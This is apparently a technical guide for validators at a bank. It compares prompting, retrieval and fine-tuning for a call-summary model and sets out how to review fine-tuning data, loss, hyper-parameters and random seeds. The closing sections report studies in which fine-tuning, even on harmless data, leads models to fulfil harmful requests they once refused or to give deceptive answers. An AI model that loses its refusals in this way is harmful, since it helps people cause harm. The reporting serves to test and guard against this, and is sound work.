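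A model may also accept a long text and use it poorly. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap* (Malikussaid and Nuha, 2025) notes that Magistral Small, a model from Mistral, accepts 128,000 tokens but has a recommended maximum of 40,000. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) reported that models often answered best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of the input. *NoLiMa* (2025) tested models by hiding a fact in a long text and asking about it in different words. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Newer models may do better, but complaint calls pose the same difficulty, because a customer may describe a duplicate payment as "you took it out twice".

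Developers can measure this on their own model. They might take 40 long transcripts and make three versions of each, with a fact planted near the start, in the middle or near the end. People can check the 120 resulting summaries quickly because they know what to look for. Repeating the test on short calls separates the effect of length from that of position. Pass rates by length are also worth reporting, but they are less precise. The longest tenth of the held-out set is only 50 calls, and if 45 of those pass, the Wilson interval runs from 78.6% to 95.7%.

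### Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning compared

A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, and a few-shot prompt adds worked examples. According to *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that the choice and order of these examples can substantially affect results. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. None of these methods changes the model's weights.

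*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compares the two methods on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Two small Google models, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a version of Gemma adapted to medicine, answered the questions with and without passages retrieved from a collection of medical explanations. Gemma scored 46.4% without retrieval and 47.3% with it, while MedGemma scored 53.3% without and 51.4% with. The gain from medical training was statistically significant, but neither change from retrieval was.

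That is good evidence about small models answering exam questions, which depend more on reasoning than on looking up facts. It is less relevant to a bank with a few thousand transcripts, because Google did the medical training. Buskila also warns that the public exam questions may have been in either model's training data, but sees no reason to think this favored one model over the other. However, the model trained on medical text seems more likely to have had those questions in its training data, so the true gain could be smaller.

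The net gain also includes losses. MedGemma correctly answered 231 questions that Gemma got wrong, but missed 144 that Gemma got right. Guessing accounts for some of these losses, since each question had four options. Even so, a validator should ask for both counts and read the answers that got worse.

*Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* (Bo, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of automatic prompt optimization with four methods of fine-tuning on two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The benchmarks were MATH and GSM8K (mathematics problems), HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several passages) and CosmosQA (commonsense reading). The table gives the best score in each group, and the last column is for methods that optimize the prompt and the weights together.

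| Model and task | Untuned | Best prompt optimization | Best fine-tuning | Best combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, MATH | 18.4 | 32.7 | 43.8 | 48.7 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 51.6 | 75.1 | 63.7 | 78.9 |
| 7B, HotpotQA | 19.9 | 43.9 | 45.9 | 55.8 |
| 7B, CosmosQA | 36.8 | 84.8 | 87.9 | 92.3 |
| 3B, MATH | 17.1 | 26.4 | 36.6 | 41.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 49.4 | 62.6 | 60.4 | 73.5 |
| 3B, HotpotQA | 4.0 | 40.5 | 51.3 | 59.1 |
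| 3B, CosmosQA | 25.0 | 72.9 | 61.2 | 87.2 |

Fine-tuning beat prompt optimization in five of the eight rows and lost in three, so neither is reliably better. A better prompt alone raised the smaller model's score from 4.0 to 40.5 on HotpotQA. If developers compare a fine-tuned model with an untuned one that has a careless prompt, they will credit fine-tuning with gains that a better prompt could have produced. Some of these gains also reflect the format of the answers. Scoring on three of the tasks required an exact match, and in one published example a fine-tuned model found the right number but did not format it as instructed.

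The value of fine-tuning also depended on the prompt. Bo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on HotpotQA with different prompts from a list of 20. Many suited the task badly, such as one that told the model to identify a location, whatever the question was. With a poor prompt, the fine-tuned model could score lower than an untuned model with an optimized prompt. A validator should therefore ask which prompt the developers trained with, whether the deployed model uses the same one, and how the untuned model performs with their best prompt.

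In finance, the clearest evidence for fine-tuning comes from text classification. Liu and colleagues compared fine-tuned versions of FinBERT with two current systems that choose among fixed options, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and TypeSafe's Jev, without fine-tuning either. FinBERT was 93% accurate on the sentiment of analysts' reports, against 81% for the better of the other two. It scored 92% against 80% at spotting forward-looking statements, and 99% against 94% at classifying environmental, social and governance topics. The fine-tuned models and the three datasets came from the same earlier research project, so a validator shown such results should check that none of the test sentences were in the training data.

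Other studies suggest that small models can gain a lot from modest amounts of data. In *Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification* (2025), Llama 3 remained competitive with earlier models after training on only 10% of the available examples. *FinLoRA* (2025) tested LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights, on 19 financial datasets and concluded that fine-tuning can significantly improve results. In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), small fine-tuned models from IBM's Granite family outperformed prompted models, including GPT-4o, at asking users to clarify a question. One kept its lead on banking questions even though its training data had not covered banking.

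Prompting and retrieval also did better when developers put more work into them. *AstuteRAG-FQA* (2025) measured the quality of answers to financial questions with F1, which combines precision and completeness. Plain retrieval scored 66.4, retrieval with better prompts 75.2, and the full system, which also sorted questions by type, 83.5. For US consumer complaints, *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding relevant past complaints to the prompt as examples improved classification.

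These experiments make fine-tuning a strong candidate when the output is a label and the bank has many correct examples. The case is weaker for summaries, where two good answers can look quite different. None of the experiments involved summarizing phone calls.

### A procedure for choosing

Developers should decide what counts as a pass before they compare models. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, treats prompting and fine-tuning as two ways of meeting the same written specification, and would choose between them on measured quality, cost and speed. Dingler argues that a team that fine-tunes without a specification and a test set is "guessing twice", about its training data and about whether the result is better. Dingler gives the example of a tool that summarizes support tickets and must assign the right severity on at least 97% of 114 reference tickets,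 which allows three errors. With 111 correct, the Wilson interval runs from 92.5% to 99.1%, so a bank would need many more tickets to establish that the tool's true accuracy is at least 97%.

The developers then try the options in order and stop at the first that meets the requirement:

1. **A simpler method that generates no text.** This might copy out the most important sentences or assign the complaint to a category.
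2. **A written prompt.** Developers should test it with and without examples, and on more than one foundation model. A prompt found by an algorithm such as GEPA also belongs at this step.
3. **Retrieval.** This is worth trying if the failures come from information that the input lacks, such as the bank's refund policy, or if similar past cases would make good examples.
4. **Fine-tuning.** This is for failures that persist with a good prompt, and only if the bank has enough good examples to train on.

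For each option they reject, developers record the model version and prompt, the score and its margin of error, typical failures, the cost, and the reason for rejecting it. They can skip a step that couldn't fix the failures they have seen, as long as they record that they skipped it.

The first step is still worth taking because simple methods sometimes perform about as well as today's language models. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna and Jev to predict from the transcript of an earnings call whether a company's next results would beat analysts' forecasts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.564 and 0.563. Averaging FinBERT's sentiment scores over the sentences of the call gave 0.561. At detecting fraud in company filings, both language models were 65% accurate and the best of the simpler classifiers was 77% accurate, but the test had only 51 filings, so the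 difference is about six filings.

The order reflects how much each option adds to the review, not how well it performs. Retrieval adds a document collection and a search method to validate, and fine-tuning adds a dataset and a training run. A bank may still have good reasons to fine-tune early, because a small tuned model can run on the bank's own servers and may be cheaper than a large one at high volume.

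### The complaint summarizer

All the figures in this example are illustrative. The bank handles 2,000 complaint calls a week, or 104,000 a year. It requires the lower end of the 95% interval on the held-out set to be at least 85%. Staff time costs $60 an hour, and marking the 300 development summaries for each option takes 50 hours, or $3,000. The bank keeps recordings on its own servers as a matter of policy, and running any generative option there costs $7,000 a year.

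| Option | Passes out of 300 | First-year cost | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying key sentences | 186 (62%) | $6,000 | Rejected: misses agreements reached over several turns |
| Written prompt with three examples | 249 (83%) | $16,000 | Rejected: often omits a second complaint |
| Same prompt, with similar past calls retrieved as examples | 252 (84%) | $28,000 | Rejected: no clear gain |
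| Stronger model on the vendor's servers, same prompt | Not tested | $17,000 | Rejected: policy on recordings |
| Fine-tuned model with the written prompt | 273 (91%) | $67,000 | Chosen |

Most of the cost of fine-tuning is people's time. Specialists write 3,000 example summaries at 15 minutes each, which takes 750 hours and costs $45,000. Training and testing take another 200 hours, or $12,000, and marking and servers make up the rest. The bank could first train on 300 examples, which would cost $4,500 in specialists' time, and see whether the pass rate changes. The sentiment results for Llama 3 make this worth trying, though learning to write summaries is harder than learning to assign labels.

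Because every option ran on the same 300 calls, the validator can compare them call by call. Retrieval passed 11 calls that the written prompt had failed and failed 8 that it had passed, which is easily due to chance. The fine-tuned model passed 36 that the written prompt had failed and failed 12 that it had passed. McNemar's test, which uses only the calls where two options disagree, gives:

(36 − 12)² / (36 + 12) = 12, so *p* ≈ 0.0005

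Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the improvement. The validator should still read the 12 new failures and look for serious errors, such as an invented refund.

Fine-tuning costs $51,000 more than the written prompt in the first year. If the eight-point gain holds up, it yields about 8,300 more acceptable summaries, at roughly $6 each. Rereading a transcript takes a member of staff ten minutes and costs the bank $10, so the extra spending is reasonable if a bad summary usually leads to a reread. If staff rarely notice bad summaries, the bank saves less time, but customers gain more from the improvement.

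The developers rejected the stronger model without a result to support the decision, which makes this the weakest entry in the record. Using that model would cost about a quarter as much as fine-tuning and would leave the bank with no training run to validate. The validator should ask whether the policy allows transcripts with names and account numbers removed. If it does, running the 300 development calls through the model would cost about $22 at assumed prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, plus the time to redact and mark them. If it doesn't, the record should give the policy as the only reason for the rejection, so that the bank reconsiders the model when the policy changes.

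Only the chosen option is tested on the held-out set. It passes 450 of 500, or 90%, slightly less than on the development set, as expected after picking the best of several options. The lower end of the Wilson interval is 87.1%, which meets the requirement.

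## Reviewing the data, loss and hyper-parameters of a fine-tuning run

Because the bank chose the fine-tuned summarizer, it must also validate the training run. The 90% pass rate measures how one finished model performed on 500 calls. It doesn't show whether the developers trained the model well, whether a second run would give the same result, or which errors came from the example summaries. Bhattacharyya and colleagues ask for reasons for the loss function and hyper-parameters, and for a review of the examples' quality and consistency, but they don't explain how to do the review.

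### From an example to a change in the weights

Each training example contains the input as the deployed model will receive it, made up of the written prompt and a transcript, followed by a specialist's summary. Suppose the developers train on 2,800 of their 3,000 examples and add the other 200 to the development set, to measure the loss on summaries the model has not trained on. Training software usually labels this development loss "validation loss" or "eval loss".

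The software runs the model over the text and notes the probability the model gave to each token the specialist wrote. The usual loss, next-token cross-entropy, averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities over the *N* tokens that count:

Loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(token | all the text before it)

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.44 adds 0.82 nats to the summed loss, and one given 0.08 adds 2.53 nats. An average loss of 0.85 nats means that the model typically gave the specialist's next token a probability of about 0.43.

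Developers choose which tokens count toward the loss, and normally count only those in the response. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) did this, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) took no loss on prompts or user turns. For the summarizer, the written prompt with its three worked examples is 10,600 tokens long, a 15-minute call is 3,000 and the summary is 200, so only 1.4% of the text should count. If the developers forget to exclude the rest, they mostly train the model to imitate phone calls.

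The main weakness of this loss is that it weights every token equally. Suppose the word "refused" is one token in a 200-token summary, and the model's probability for it falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The average loss for that summary rises by only 0.011 nats, although the model will now usually get the outcome of the complaint wrong. O'Neill and colleagues treat learning rates as equivalent if their losses are within 0.01 nats of the best. That tolerance is reasonable for tuning, but a validator can't use the loss to look for serious errors.

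Next, the software computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each trainable weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, give the simplest form of the step, where η is the learning rate:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Most developers use a refinement called AdamW, which scales the step separately for each weight. Each step uses the average gradient over a batch of examples. One pass through all the 2,800 examples is an epoch, which takes 175 steps with batches of 16.

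Developers also need to decide when to stop training. They can fix the number of epochs in advance, or save checkpoints (copies of the weights) during training and keep the one with the lowest development loss. O'Neill and colleagues tested whether lower loss goes with better output, as graded by an AI judge. It did when they varied only the learning rate and batch size for one model and task, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. Loss was an unreliable guide to quality across model families. On some tasks, untuned Llama models had lower losses than Qwen models of similar size but scored worse. Developers can therefore use loss to choose a learning rate, but they should compare foundation models by pass rate.

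### Preference tuning

Some developers add a stage in which each transcript comes with two summaries, one that a reviewer preferred and one that the reviewer rejected. In direct preference optimization, a common method, the loss for a pair is:

Loss = −ln σ(β × (gain for preferred − gain for rejected))

A summary's gain is the increase in the logarithm of its probability since the stage began, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). The loss therefore depends on the difference between the two summaries' gains and no longer on the probability of one correct text.

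The strength parameter β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. With β at 0.1, the gap must reach about 30 before the loss falls to 0.05, while at 0.5 a gap of 6 is enough. A low β lets training change the model much more. The loss starts at ln 2, or 0.69, for any β, so a different starting value in the log suggests a faulty set-up. Validators should also ask for the two gains separately, because the loss can fall while both summaries become less likely, if the rejected one's likelihood falls more.

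### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning changes all the model's weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves them frozen and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside each chosen weight matrix W. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company in September 2025, gives the standard form:

W′ = W + (α/*r*)BA

Here *r* is the rank, which sets how thin A and B are, and α is a scaling factor. Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096:

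2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, or 0.78% of the matrix

B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly like the foundation model when training begins. Developers can later merge BA into W or keep it as a separate file, called an adapter. If they keep it separate, someone could start the production server without it. The validator can rule this out by running a few test transcripts in production and comparing the summaries with those on file.

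LoRA usually performs about as well as full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues compared them on nine models and four business tasks. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement, and its output was judged to be as good. Differences in learning rates may explain much of the remaining disagreement between studies. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) used 15 random seeds for each method. With learning rates fixed in advance, 10 of the LoRA runs on one model scored below the worst full fine-tuning run. With rates selected for each method, every LoRA run came within a point of full fine-tuning's median.

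Models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning can differ even when their scores are similar. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found very different structure in their weight matrices, so a validator should not assume that test results for one method carry over to the other.

### What each hyper-parameter does to the loss curves

| Hyper-parameter | What it sets | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
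|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Size of each change to the weights | Losses still falling when training ends | Loss jumps, or ends well above its lowest point |
| Epochs | Passes through the examples | Losses still falling when training ends | Training loss falls while development loss rises |
| Batch size | Examples averaged in each step | Jagged training loss | Smooth but slow fall, because there are few steps |
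| Rank | Size of A and B | Loss levels off above that of higher-rank runs | Almost none; the adapter is just larger |
| Layers with adapters | Which matrices training can affect | Slower fall than with all layers | Almost none |

Too low a learning rate and too few epochs look alike in a training log. To tell them apart, the developers need a second run that changes only one of them.

### Learning rate

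Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on mathematics with LoRA and averaged three runs for each setting. These are some of their accuracy scores, in percent:

| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000011 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.00011 | 18.4 | 15.7 | 13.7 |
| 0.0002 | 20.0 | 17.5 | 15.9 |
| 0.00063 | 18.0 | 20.5 | 19.6 |
| 0.0011 | 11.7 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
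| 0.002 | 1.5 | 13.3 | 17.0 |
| 0.0063 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each of the three batch sizes reaches about 20%, but only with a good learning rate. The best learning rate rises with the batch size, so a developer who changes one should retest the other.

O'Neill and colleagues found a simpler rule. A LoRA learning rate of 0.001 was close to the best for all models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the best rate barely depended on batch size. In the table above, however, that rate would be a poor choice for batches of 16. The scaling factor, α, may explain part of the conflict, because O'Neill and colleagues set it to 32, while Lee and colleagues set it equal to the rank, 128. Thinking Machines show that the size of the first updates depends on the product of α and the learning rate, so a rate of 0.00025 with an α of 128 starts training about as fast as a rate of 0.001 with an α of 32. A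 learning rate in a specification file is therefore hard to interpret unless the file also records α.

The studies also differ on how much higher LoRA's best learning rate is than that of full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines put it at about 10 times as high, and perhaps 15 times in runs of under 100 steps, while O'Neill and colleagues found about 33 times. Thinking Machines kept the rate constant, whereas O'Neill and colleagues reduced it gradually along a cosine curve. When O'Neill and colleagues reran one model at a constant rate, 0.001 became clearly worse and 0.0003 did about as well as before, which would bring their ratio close to 10. At either ratio, a developer who switches from full fine-tuning to LoRA and keeps the old rate will probably undertrain the model.

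Developers may also justify an unusual variant of LoRA by its higher score. Lee and colleagues tuned plain LoRA and nine variants and found that their best scores differed by only 1–2%. Of 64 earlier papers they examined, 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate, which can mislead. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.1 on a mathematics test at a very low rate, against 52.8 for plain LoRA, but across all the rates tested, plain LoRA reached a higher peak than most variants. The validator should ask for scores at three or more rates and check that the best score is not at the lowest or highest rate, which would mean the developers should have tested a wider range.

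### Epochs, batch size, rank and layers

In every run with 5,000 examples, O'Neill and colleagues saw the development loss reach its lowest point by about two epochs, then rise through eight. Even so, the output after eight epochs was judged as good or better on the trained task, though the models became worse at following other instructions. Two epochs is therefore a sensible default, and a developer who wants more should justify them with pass rates.

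In all 12 comparisons, training on 10,000 different examples gave a lower loss than going through 5,000 examples twice as often, by 16% on average. The bank might still reasonably decline to add another 2,800 summaries, which would take specialists 700 hours and cost $42,000. These results also come from unusually clean data, because a model had drafted each example and revised it until it passed the same evaluation that later scored the trained models. O'Neill and colleagues, who work for Baseten, which sells model services, acknowledge that this evaluation is not independent of the training.

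On a 10,000-example dataset, Thinking Machines found that large batches hurt LoRA's performance more than that of full fine-tuning, whatever LoRA's rank. Both methods did best with small batches. Large batches would also give the summarizer few training steps, because it has few examples. An epoch would take 175 steps with batches of 16, but only 44 with batches of 64.

Rank matters less than its prominence in specification files suggests. In O'Neill and colleagues' tests, rank 8 was 0.006–0.010 nats worse than rank 64, and rank 128 improved on 64 by less than 0.001 where it improved at all. They did not tune the learning rate separately for each rank, which may account for some of the difference. Thinking Machines offer a way to estimate whether a rank is large enough. A network can store about 2 bits per weight, and memorizing a text takes about 1 bit per token. The bank's 2,800 summaries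 contain 560,000 tokens, so memorizing them would take roughly 560,000 bits. Even at rank 1, LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million weights, which can store about 6 million bits, so rank 16 gives the summarizer more than enough capacity.

The choice of layers has a larger effect. A language model alternates between attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the weights. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention layers alone did clearly worse, even with the same number of trained weights, and recommends putting adapters on every layer. Slower learning may be worth accepting, however, if the examples contain facts that the model should not absorb.

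### Facts the foundation model does not know

Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested models on factual questions they had to answer from memory. The models were slow to learn facts they didn't already know, and as they learned them, they made more errors about facts they had known before. Stopping training early reduced these errors.

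Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. A small Qwen model's accuracy on other facts it already knew peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, there was no such fall. Training only the attention layers prevented most of the fall, because the model learned just 1% of the unknown facts. Self-distillation, which adds a penalty to the loss when the model's output probabilities drift from those of an earlier copy, limited the fall to 2 points and still let the model learn unknown facts.

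Other work also finds that fine-tuning on new facts can increase hallucination. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that hallucination rates rose most when every example of one type of fact was new, and that adding a few known facts late in training reduced them substantially. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that mixing old material into the training data only partly helped. The model may also fail to gain usable knowledge. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned Llama-2 did not reason reliably about the new material.

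None of these experiments tested summaries, where the facts are in the input. The most likely danger for the summarizer is a training example whose summary includes something the transcript does not. For example, a specialist with the case file open might write that the bank later refunded the fee. Fine-tuning trains the model to produce that statement even though nothing in the call supports it, and enough such examples could teach it to invent outcomes. Facts that change, such as fees and refund rules, belong in the prompt or a retrieved document, where staff can correct them without retraining the model.

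If the developers do want the model to learn facts, they can first sort the facts into known and unknown with the method Kaplan and colleagues used. The developers ask the untuned model about each fact several times, with different worked examples in the prompt. A fact is known if every answer is right and unknown if none is.

### Checking the example summaries

A validator can start with a random sample of 200 examples and check each statement in the summaries against the transcripts. If none of them contains an invented outcome, the rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 45 of the 3,000 examples, by the formula used earlier for rare errors. Software can search the rest for amounts and dates that appear in a summary but not in its transcript. Someone has to read what it flags, because a caller's "forty bucks" may appear in the summary as $40. Software can also find card numbers and other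 personal details to remove. It can sort the examples by their loss at the end of training, and those with the highest loss are worth reading because wrong summaries are often hard for the model to predict.

The sample should also resemble the bank's calls. The validator can compare the mix of products, call lengths and outcomes in the examples with the mix in a few weeks of real calls. If the bank refuses 40% of refund requests but only 5% of the examples include a refusal, the model has had little training on the case where an error does the most harm.

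To measure consistency, two reviewers should mark the same summaries without seeing each other's marks. Suppose they mark 200. Both pass 160, both fail 16, and they disagree on 24, with each the stricter one on 12. They agree 88% of the time, which sounds good. But each passes 86% of the summaries, so they would agree on 76% by chance (0.86² + 0.14²). Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond chance:

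κ = (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.5

Agreement halfway between chance and perfect is too low for marks that will determine what the model learns. The reviewers should discuss the 24 disagreements, tighten the written definition of a pass, and mark a new sample.

To check the writing itself, the bank can have two specialists summarize the same 50 calls. It can then compare which facts each includes, rather than calculate kappa, because two good summaries can use different words. The facts to compare are every complaint, the amount, what the bank decided and what happens next. If one specialist records a customer's second complaint in 45 of the 50 calls and the other in 28, the model is learning from two different standards. The remedy is a clearer writing guide and corrected examples, because changing the learning rate won't make the examples consistent.

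A good test score does not prove that the fine-tuning examples are clean. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers trained Llama-2 with 40% of the labels deliberately wrong. Performance was unharmed with one random seed and fell by 11% with another, and the model collapsed with a third.

### How much the random seed matters

The seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines the starting values of LoRA's A matrix and the order of the training examples. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They had spent weeks trying to explain smaller differences, and the 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or training recipe.

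They calculated that, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs of each version, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes about 40. The standard deviation is a rough estimate from three runs, and scores on other tasks may vary less, but few developers do anywhere near 11 runs.

Changing the random seed can change individual answers even when average accuracy is steady. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large, an older model that classifies text, with five seeds. Its accuracy on one set of yes-or-no questions stayed near 85%, but any two runs gave different answers to about 5% of them. The seed can also affect safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama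 model five times, changing only the seed, and found that the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%.

This weakens part of the case for the bank's summarizer. McNemar's test made luck in the choice of calls a poor explanation for the fine-tuned model's eight-point lead over the written prompt, but it does not cover luck in the seed. If the summarizer varied as much as the Greek model, that lead would be less than two standard deviations. The held-out result still stands, because the bank tested the same weights it will deploy. It remains uncertain whether fine-tuning is reliably better than prompting here, and whether a retrained model would be as good. Two more runs with new seeds would cost about $6,000 in marking, which is modest beside the $67,000 the bank is spending. The developers should report all three scores, not just the best.

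### Records to request

- **Starting point:** the exact foundation model, with the versions of the training software.
- **Examples:** every example used, who wrote it, and which set it was in.
- **One processed example:** the text as the model received it, with the tokens that count marked.
- **Loss:** the formula and, for preference tuning, β and the model used as the starting point.
- **Settings:** learning rate and schedule, batch size, epochs, rank, α, layers and seed, with results for the alternatives tried.
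- **Log:** training and development loss throughout, the development loss before training, and the number of tokens counted at each step.
- **Weights:** the saved checkpoints, which one the developers chose, and why.

The saved weights matter more than the seed. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of AI tutoring, did not fix the training seed and ran each condition once. Anyone can reproduce its reported analyses from the released adapters, even though they cannot repeat the training exactly or measure how much it varies between runs.

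### Three faults in the summarizer's log

The figures below are illustrative. Each run uses batches of 16. Each pair of numbers shows the average training loss over an epoch, then the development loss at the end of that epoch.

| | Sound run | Learning rate too high | Whole text counted | Same calls in both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Tokens counted per step | 3,200 | 3,200 | 220,800 | 3,200 |
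| Development loss before training | 1.30 | 1.30 | 2.10 | 1.30 |
| Epoch 1 | 0.95 / 0.88 | 3.10 / 3.40 | 0.62 / 0.46 | 0.95 / 0.82 |
| Epoch 2 | 0.80 / 0.85 | 2.80 / 2.90 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.80 / 0.67 |
| Epoch 4 | 0.45 / 1.02 | 2.70 / 2.80 | 0.40 / 0.47 | 0.45 / 0.49 |

In the sound run, the development loss is lowest after epoch 2 and then rises, so the developers keep the checkpoint from epoch 2.

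If the **learning rate is too high**, for example because someone left out a zero after the decimal point, the development loss ends far above its value before training, and the model is worse than the one the bank started with. O'Neill and colleagues screened their runs by comparing these two losses, and all 38 runs that failed had the highest learning rate they tried. An early checkpoint from such a run can look acceptable, but the developers should still lower the rate and train again.

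**The loss was computed on the whole text, not only the summary.** It is about half that of the sound run because 10,600 of the 13,800 tokens in each example are the same written prompt, which the model soon predicts almost perfectly. If the loss is near zero on the prompt, 2.0 on the transcript and 1.0 on the summary, the average is 0.45. A hurried reviewer might take the lower loss for a better model. The mistake is visible in the token count, which is 220,800 even though 16 summaries of 200 tokens contain only 3,200.

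An export error put many calls in the archive twice, and the developers then split the archive at random, so many of the development examples have copies in the training set. The development loss therefore keeps falling along with the training loss. Developers who trust this log will train for four epochs or more, when two would have been enough. The validator's search for near-duplicates would find these copies. Once the developers have split the calls again by customer, the development loss should start to rise at about the same point as in the sound run.

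## Testing what fine-tuning changed outside its task

The summarizer's training log and 90% pass rate cover only call summaries. But LoRA's added matrices act on all text the model processes, and the loss has no term for the model's other behavior. Training can therefore damage that behavior without the log showing it.

Researchers have found that a fine-tuned model may forget abilities, fulfil harmful requests it used to refuse, or give harmful and deceptive answers on subjects unrelated to its fine-tuning. A model can show one of these changes without the others, so each needs its own test.

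Changes outside the task matter less if the summarizer receives only transcripts and nobody will ask it for help with a crime. They still matter because some callers threaten staff or talk about suicide, and some employees admit misconduct. A held-out set of 500 calls may contain only a few of these. The bank may also reuse the tuned model elsewhere.

### Forgotten abilities

Later work mostly agrees with the main finding of *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), which is stated in its title. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, on one task after another. Full fine-tuning lost an average of 19.9 percentage points on the earlier tasks, while LoRA lost 0.6. But LoRA also learned less, with a final accuracy across the tasks of 59.5%, compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning. *Mitigating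 Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) and *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) both treat forgetting under LoRA as an unsolved problem.

How much a model forgets varies widely. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight recent open-weight models with LoRA on 13 datasets designed to cause misbehavior, and tested science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following before and after. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points on average and Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9, while the other six changed by 1.7 or less. Other damage may not show up in these scores. Qwen3-8B gained a point on them, but its share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points.

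For the summarizer, the abilities most worth testing are those the prompt relies on but the training examples rarely exercise. For example, the prompt may tell the model to report a failed recording instead of summarizing it. If all 2,800 training examples contain a normal summary, training has rewarded the model for writing one every time. Developers can make 50 garbled transcripts and compare how the model handles them before and after training.

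### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning could weaken a chat model's refusals even when the training data contained nothing harmful. The largest follow-up cited here is Cao, Lyu and colleagues' *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026). They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using only harmless data, and sent each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 versions, the share of requests fulfilled rose by at least 10 percentage points.

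The results depended heavily on the kind of training data. The table covers seven of the models, each trained with LoRA on 1,600 examples, using three random seeds.

| Training data | Content | Versions with weakened refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General requests and answers | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly | General requests and answers | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca | Coding requests and answers | 15 of 21 |
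| GSM8K | Mathematics word problems | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 |

All three GSM8K cases came from one model, OLMo-2-13B. Full fine-tuning did more harm than LoRA. On the three request-and-answer datasets, two models fulfilled 41–84% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning and 23–59% after LoRA. Changing only the seed shifted the result by up to 26 points.

Call summaries fall between these kinds of data, since they are a single task in a fixed format but consist of free text. A narrow task does not guarantee safety, however. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial loss of refusals after training Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, whereas in Cao and colleagues' tests the same model, trained on the same dataset, fulfilled no more than 1.4% of harmful requests. The difference probably comes from training settings or from how each team measured refusals.

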